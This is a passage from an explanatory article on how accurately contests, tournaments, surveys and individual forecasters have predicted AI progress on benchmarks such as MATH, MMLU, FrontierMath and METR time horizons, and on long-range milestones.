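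The Google researchers then created Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas, which developers usually remove or garble when cleaning web text. The extra training raised the score from 8.8% to 33.6%. It mattered far more than size, since a version of Minerva with only 8 billion parameters scored 14.1%, well above the full-sized PaLM.

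The rest of the gain came from voting. The model wrote 64 different solutions to each problem, and the researchers took the most common final answer. This helps because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. Voting raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%. With voting, even the 62-billion-parameter version reached 43.4%, passing the 40% mark with about a trillion trillion times fewer parameters than the trend line required.

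In *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) mention a common belief that machines would need major advances in design and training, outside tools such as a programming language, or even a "profound paradigm shift" to solve mathematical problems. Minerva had the same design as PaLM and no calculator. Other researchers had already published its voting method and the practice of prompting models to reason in steps. Experts had been right that larger models alone would not solve MATH, but they wrongly took this to mean that a solution was far away.

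Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the cutoff date for the first round of the contest. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The best published score before then was 6.9%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too *high*.

That wouldn't have helped the forecasters for long. They expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva had almost reached their 2025 forecast three years early. The published record also seems to have been out of date. OpenAI already offered davinci-002 to the public, but nobody had published its score on the full test. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it, it scored 19.1%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI that reviewed the contest in 2023, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20%.

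### What Steinhardt and his colleagues had expected

Steinhardt was astonished by how optimistic the forecasts were when they came in in 2021. The best score was about 7%, and the forecasters expected more than 50% within four years. He wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. Continuing their trend would give about 80% by 2028, which he wrote "still just seems wild to me". He assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, but wondered how they had got their numbers.

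Steinhardt suspects that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than he did. He thought he expected somewhat faster progress than most of his colleagues did, and some of his students said much faster. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. This evidence is thin, and Planned Obsolescence looked for comparable predictions by other researchers but found none. Steinhardt may also have misjudged his colleagues. Respondents to the 2022 survey of language researchers overestimated how much their colleagues believed in scaling, and if he did the same, his colleagues were even more doubtful than he supposed.

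### Excuses for the forecasters

The contest forecasters may not have tried very hard, but a group paid for a separate forecast also thought such rapid progress unlikely. The contest prizes, shared among 60 to 70 people, came to about $80 each per benchmark, or $20 per question. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they saw only about a 25% chance of a higher record in 2026. Since a record can't fall, they must have thought so high a score by 2022 even less likely.

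Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which could have made them look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, a Samotsvety member who also entered the contest, said he hadn't used the full width available on MATH, and was 90% sure the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. On MMLU, he had wanted a wider range than he could enter, and he gave a 40% chance that it would have included the result. The software may therefore explain some of the miss on MMLU, but hardly any of the miss on MATH.

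Lifland (2022), in *Personal forecasting retrospective*, blames his own reasoning instead. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. He had also paid too little attention to how quickly models had mastered earlier language tests. On one of these, SuperGLUE, they had passed the human score in about a year and a half. The researcher Owain Evans gave another example, a test called LAMBADA, on which the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. That is very close to what happened on MATH, and anyone could have looked it up in 2021. (Evans admitted that he was making the point with hindsight.)

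Lifland came 70th out of 146 in the contest, slightly above average, despite both misses. He then moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. It happened in 2025, still eight years before his revised date.

Someone who had bet publicly against rapid AI progress concluded from Minerva's result that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. This person had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and only downloaded the problems after the result. Many were routine, and the calculator website Wolfram Alpha could solve some of them. The previous record had also been set with a model no larger than GPT-2. The other party to the bet replied that if existing models had abilities nobody had brought out, this was itself a reason to expect faster progress.

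The bettor's explanation is partly right. MATH was easier than its reputation, as anyone who spent an hour on the problems would have seen. But Steinhardt knew the problems well and still expected slow progress. The explanation also doesn't account for MMLU, where the forecasters underestimated progress too, though by less.

### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

After the first round Steinhardt urged researchers to put their expectations on record, and in July 2022 he did so himself. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, sets out forecasts for the following June that came from a one-hour meeting with his research group. They approached the MATH question from several directions:

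- **The trend.** The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, which would take it to 85%. On other benchmarks a large early jump usually gave way to slower gains. At 60% of the earlier pace, the score would be 71%.
- **Known improvements.** The group listed ways to make Minerva better and estimated what each was worth. If a large company tried, the median gain was 21 points, which again gave 71%.
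- **The chance that nothing happens.** From how often companies had published major language models and mathematical ones, Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at 12%.

He also noted that he had underestimated progress before. His first median forecast was 71%. He raised it to 73% after looking at Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions, where the median was 74%. His final distribution was wide, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

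For MMLU, Steinhardt chose a median of 82%. Chinchilla held the overall record, but Minerva was much better at the scientific and mathematical subjects, which make up a third of the test. A single model with the strengths of these two existing models would score about 74%. Hypermind's forecasters had a median of only 72.5%, which Steinhardt said in his post seemed too low. The forecasters had another month to change their forecasts.

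Steinhardt (2023) reports the results in *AI forecasting two years in*. The best MATH score was 69.6%, from the OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecast for MATH was reasonable, but the MMLU result was again far outside its distribution. One participant suggested that the site encouraged low guesses by showing the current record next to the question.

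Because Steinhardt had written down his reasons, he could also check whether he had been right by luck. He compared his list of improvements to MATH with a rough estimate of where the gain had come from:

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 (points) | Estimated in 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better method than majority voting | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training data | about 5 | −1 |
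| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | not considered | 2 |

The estimates add up to 18 points, a little less than the actual rise of 19.3. They are guesses, since OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. The largest gain probably came from training the model on its own solutions to practice problems, keeping only those that reached the right answer. The OpenAI researchers did this only to make the model set out its steps in a consistent format, but in earlier work by other researchers a similar procedure had raised scores on a simpler mathematics test from 74% to 82%.

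Steinhardt had forgotten that a new model might be worse than the old one in some respects. One of the figures is negative because GPT-4 had received much less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. The zero in the table is a little misleading because the same OpenAI paper included a better method than majority voting, worth about 10 points. That method relied on training data that the contest's rules excluded. If it had counted, the score would have been about 80%, still well within his range.

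Two good results are too few to show that a forecaster is calibrated, and 2023 was an easier year to predict. The MATH record had just jumped by 43 points, so expecting further gains took no special insight. But the change in Steinhardt's method is informative. In 2021 he relied on his sense of what was plausible, and a score of 50% on MATH by 2025 seemed almost impossible. A year later he used trends, a list of possible improvements and other people's forecasts, and his predictions were close on both tests.

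He concludes that experts' formal forecasts deserve more trust than their informal remarks. He had originally judged his colleagues by what they said in hallway conversations. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts had to state probabilities, with some money at stake, and their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were better than he would have guessed. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that scores on both benchmarks still came in well above expectations. He thinks effort explains part of the difference between the formal forecasts and the informal remarks, and that experts who agree to enter a tournament may also be better forecasters than those who don't. If he is right about effort, the hallway remarks better reflect experts' intuitions, and the tournament forecasts show how well similar experts can forecast when they don't rely on intuition alone.

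### Both tests today

MATH no longer separates the best models. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) closed at the start of 2025 with a best score of 94.8%. The original Hypermind forecast for the middle of that year was 52%. Even the Metaculus forecast of July 2022, made after Minerva's result was known, was 88%. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running its 500-problem version on new models, and its *MATH 500* (2026) lists a top score of 96.4%.

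Models may score this high partly because they have memorised the problems, which have been on the internet for years. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of each problem in a 500-problem sample. The model completed more than half of the problems word for word. But memorisation can't explain the gold medal at the 2025 olympiad, because the problems there were new.

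In December 2023, Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model scored 90.0% on MMLU, just above the estimated score of human experts. Scores can't rise much further, partly because some of the official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) rechecked a sample of the questions by hand and found enough errors to call for a corrected version of the test.

Researchers now measure AI's mathematical ability with much harder problems, such as those in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which experts wrote to test the limits of the best systems. Mathematicians also use AI in their own work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

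## Experts compared with superforecasters

Steinhardt's contest did not separate specialists from everyone else, so it could not show whether knowing the field helps a forecaster. Later projects compared experts with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments of mostly geopolitical questions. If experience with AI gives experts a reliable sense of what it will be able to do next, they should do better than superforecasters on questions about AI, even if superforecasters are better at forecasting in general.

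### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Superforecasters could therefore learn whatever the AI experts were able to put into words.

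By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about how well AI systems would do on tests: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened. The table lists these probabilities and the corresponding surprise in bits.

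| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

The median superforecaster expected Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. The experts' 8.6% is not a terrible forecast on its own, but AI did better than expected on all four tests, and the misses were correlated, as in Steinhardt's contest. The forecasters also had a warning, because Google published Minerva's score on MATH months before the tournament closed.

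The AI experts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters on every test, and they had thought Olympiad gold nearly four times as likely. Experience with AI might have taught them something they couldn't pass on in an argument. Or experts may simply have had more faith in the technologies they worked on, since climate experts also predicted faster progress than the superforecasters. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had said $4.50 and the median climate expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

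Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 3rd.

Individual participants did not beat two rules that need no expertise, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules suited many of the questions, which asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. A median reduces the effect of errors in opposite directions, but it can't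 remove an error that most people share, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly.

The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%, a proportionally wider gap than for Olympiad gold.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

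Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI, invited people to forecast what would happen by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 421 people took part, most of whom came through the website's newsletter and its posts on X. On the whole, they were junior people who already believed that AI was moving fast. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

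| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
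| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the program that the model starts from and 1 is the score of a human expert's solution.)

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%. A later correction raised the result to 72.6%, so the forecast was clearly too low.

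The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecasts was partly luck. While people were filling in the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result. The median afterwards was about 10% above it, which suggests that the later forecasters overreacted slightly to a single impressive model. Combined, the forecasts gave 40%. The jump was probably smaller than it looked, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing and Epoch AI later measured o3 at 18.7%.

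Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, where their predictions were too low. Some who explained their reasoning judged the tasks to be hard and did not extend the trend in scores. Many also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because this would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters' predictions were too high. They argued that companies were working hard to raise this score, and that scores usually rise quickly once models have passed the middle of the scale. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were right and is slightly puzzled that the score did not get closer to 90%.

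Revenue grew about twice as much as the forecast allowed. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of December. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

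About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. This group was reasonably well calibrated on the benchmarks, where 70% to 87% of the ranges contained the result, but less so on revenue, where only 58% did.

Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the benchmarks. A year of benchmark scores therefore could not show which group was right about when human-level AI will arrive. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far away, if they doubt that the benchmarks measure the abilities that matter.

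### The panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs an ongoing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute asks members of the public some of the same questions. Philip Tetlock, whose research on political forecasts led to the idea of superforecasters, is the institute's chief scientist.

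In late 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, apparently five years early. However, a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more problems than those models had solved between them, a much smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

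FrontierMath scores rose over a longer period and are clearer evidence. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's. Todd reports that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The respondents to the AI Digest survey had predicted 40% for the end of *2025*, at least seven months before Todd predicted 32% for the end of *2026*. Most of them were early in their careers, so expertise can't explain why they did better. They already believed that progress was fast, and many had just watched the score jump by more than 20 points. By August that jump was no longer recent, and there hadn't been another.

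Todd's October 2026 review compares forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. They were right to expect no large effect on employment or on the size of the economy by now.

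Among the groups Todd considered, only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and he thinks only slightly. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. "Slightly" understates the error, since 18 months is three times as long as six. But the adjusted forecasts would still have been a better guide than the superforecasters' medians, and the leaders' record runs against the common view that they exaggerate wildly to raise money.

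The scenario "AI 2027" made the same kind of error. In early 2026, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

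Todd's ranking of the groups needs some caution because it covers a short period of unusually fast AI progress, which favors anyone inclined to give high numbers. In a slow period, the ranking could be reversed, as it was for climate technology. His explanation of his own errors is more useful. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. Epoch AI found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answers and developers can train the model on the correct ones. The forecasters who missed by the most were often predicting scores in these subjects.

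Todd also overlooked that, on a percentage scale, going from 2% to 4% may take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts then became more accurate. His forecast of $225 billion a year in revenue at the end of 2026 may even be too high.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Benchmark scores become uninformative when models get nearly everything right. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation METR proposed a measure with no fixed maximum, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

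METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

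p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/b). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours if b were 1, but only 45 minutes if b were 0.5. A forecast of one horizon therefore can't simply stand in for a forecast of the other.

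The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, not how long it can work unattended, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR times are new to the project, so they take longer than an employee who knows it well.

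The measurements are least certain for the best models. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 took eight hours or more, up from 14. None took more than 30 hours. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often introduces an error of a factor of two in either direction. It also found that, for recent models, fitting other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% or double the 80% horizon. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this set.

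The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

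The expert panel forecast the 80% horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

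The panel apparently treated the recent speed-up as temporary, though it may have reached its numbers in other ways. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in late April becomes about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is the experts' median. More recent models had been doubling the record about every four months, which gives roughly six hours. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

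In this survey, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts. The median superforecaster expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Since the summer of 2025, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. They seem to have corrected their error faster than experts did, although it was larger to begin with.

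### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. Her forecasts were somewhat too high on most of the benchmarks and, like nearly everyone's, much too low on revenue. On 14 January 2026, she published forecasts for the year, including one for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year.

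The record was then just under five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Progress seemed to have sped up recently, so Cotra raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. She knew the data well and made the forecast carefully.

Five weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) withdrew her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed by the individual results. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had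 also written a web browser and a compiler, each of which would take one person weeks or months, though these projects had unusually precise specifications. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

Cotra also wondered whether the measure would remain meaningful for tasks this long. Several people can't usefully share the fixing of a small bug, because each step depends on the last, but a project that takes months can be divided, and much of it may be a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete a project of any size by dividing it among copies of itself. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole,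 but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

METR then built a new, harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. This is close to Cotra's January median and about a quarter of her March guess. If the two task sets are comparable, she was right the first time and then overreacted to one noisy measurement, much as some forecasters had overreacted to o3.

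But the task sets don't seem to be comparable. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is little more than one doubling in over nine months, whereas Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 12 hours would have grown to about 75 by late November and nearly 100 by the end of the year, about what Cotra guessed in March. Either the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, or the 12-hour estimate was too high. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to allow the second explanation.

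An independent check supports trusting the rate of growth more than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. An error of that size in the November figure would put the true value anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Even 62 hours is short of 100, so the March guess could be right only if the difference between the task sets accounts for the shortfall.

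The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. When METR tried models on work that calls for judgment, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had found for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These results do not refute Cotra's forecasts, which were about software tasks like METR's, but a reader who took "100 hours" to mean any 100 hours of office work would have been badly misled.

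Cotra did not become more cautious. In early November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's AI had already sped up the company's progress dramatically, and that a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded.

Her two forecasts for the end of 2026 have to be scored differently. In January she predicted the number METR would publish, and she expected METR to need new tasks to measure it. That forecast looks very good, since 27 hours is well inside her range. In March she guessed the horizon that models would have on tasks like those in the old set, and said METR might struggle to create enough of them to measure it. METR's new set is harder, so 27 hours doesn't show whether that guess was far too high or nearly right.

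## Surveys of when AI will reach milestones

Cotra and the contest forecasters predicted results at most a few years ahead. The most quoted forecasts about AI are for a much later date, when machines will be able to do everything people can. News reports often take that date from surveys of AI researchers. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The latest results were published in 2026.

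### How AI Impacts collects the dates

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI research venues. According to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts reached about 18,500 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses (15%). The 2016 and 2022 rounds had covered only two of the six venues, but in 2023 researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers.

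When 85% of people don't reply to a survey, those who do may be unusual. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this as a weakness of expert surveys, because researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more willing to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. But Grace found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond. They also expected human-level machines sooner, so correcting for this would make the forecasts slightly earlier.

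Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. Some were about when specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. AI Impacts put every question about dates in two formats. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half saw three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the chance of success within each.

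Either way, a respondent supplied three points on a curve that shows how the probability rises over time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. They then averaged the curves year by year. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone by year t, the combined forecast from n respondents is

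F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

The headline date, when the experts' average probability reaches 50%, isn't the same as the date by which half of them expect the milestone. If one respondent is certain that it will come by 2030 and another is certain that it won't come before 2100, their average rises to 50% in 2030 and stays there for 70 years. A third respondent could then move the headline date by decades.

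Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much such choices matter. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it can't always pass through three points, but replacing it with a more flexible curve hardly changed the combined result. Using the median probability for each year instead of the mean changed it more. Averaging the years themselves wouldn't work, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. The median estimate of the time until machines had an even chance of being able to do every job was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

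### What became of the 2016 milestones

The 2016 round included 32 specific tasks. Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, using the median answers from respondents who had named years. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones and estimated that the experts had expected about nine by then.

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | What happened |
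|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Reached by February 2023 |
| Win at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 2021 | Reached by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Reached by February 2023 |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | Reached by February 2023 |
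| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | Reached in 2026 |

Of the ten milestones that AI had reached, six had a median forecast date of 2026, so they came at least three years early. But four other milestones, including laundry, were overdue. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. These errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

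Levermore gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21 and called them "pretty accurate". He found that they would have scored worse if they had put every milestone one and a half times as far away (about 0.27) or brought every milestone closer by the same factor (0.29). This suggests that they judged the overall pace well. It is less clear whether they knew which milestones would come first, because a forecaster who gave all 32 the same 28% chance, equivalent to expecting nine, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts.

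That comparison is a little harsh on the experts, because Levermore's method rounded probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within five years and an even chance within ten, he scored it as 10%. The order of their forecasts also had some value, since shuffling them among the milestones at random made the score much worse, at 0.31. By early 2023, AI had reached four of the eight milestones that the experts had given at least an even chance of being reached by then, and six of the other 24.

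Levermore also had to decide whether a task was "feasible", and labs may have been able to do things they never tried or announced. For instance, he judged that AI couldn't yet earn high marks for a high school essay, which the experts had predicted for 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after he published his analysis, and it could write such essays easily.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

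The survey's most quoted result concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents received a question about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member.

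| Survey round | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. The change is too large to be sampling noise, and the mix of question formats doesn't explain it. Even with the format that produced later dates, the 2023 forecast was a 50% chance within 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

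The 69-year gap between the two columns in 2023 is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The second date therefore shouldn't be later than the first, yet it has been more than 60 years later in all three rounds. AI Impacts randomly assigned one question to 1,714 people and the other to 774, so the two groups should have had similar opinions.

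The raw answers that Adamczewski collected show the effect of the question format as well:

| Question in 2023 | Median number of years until an even chance | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

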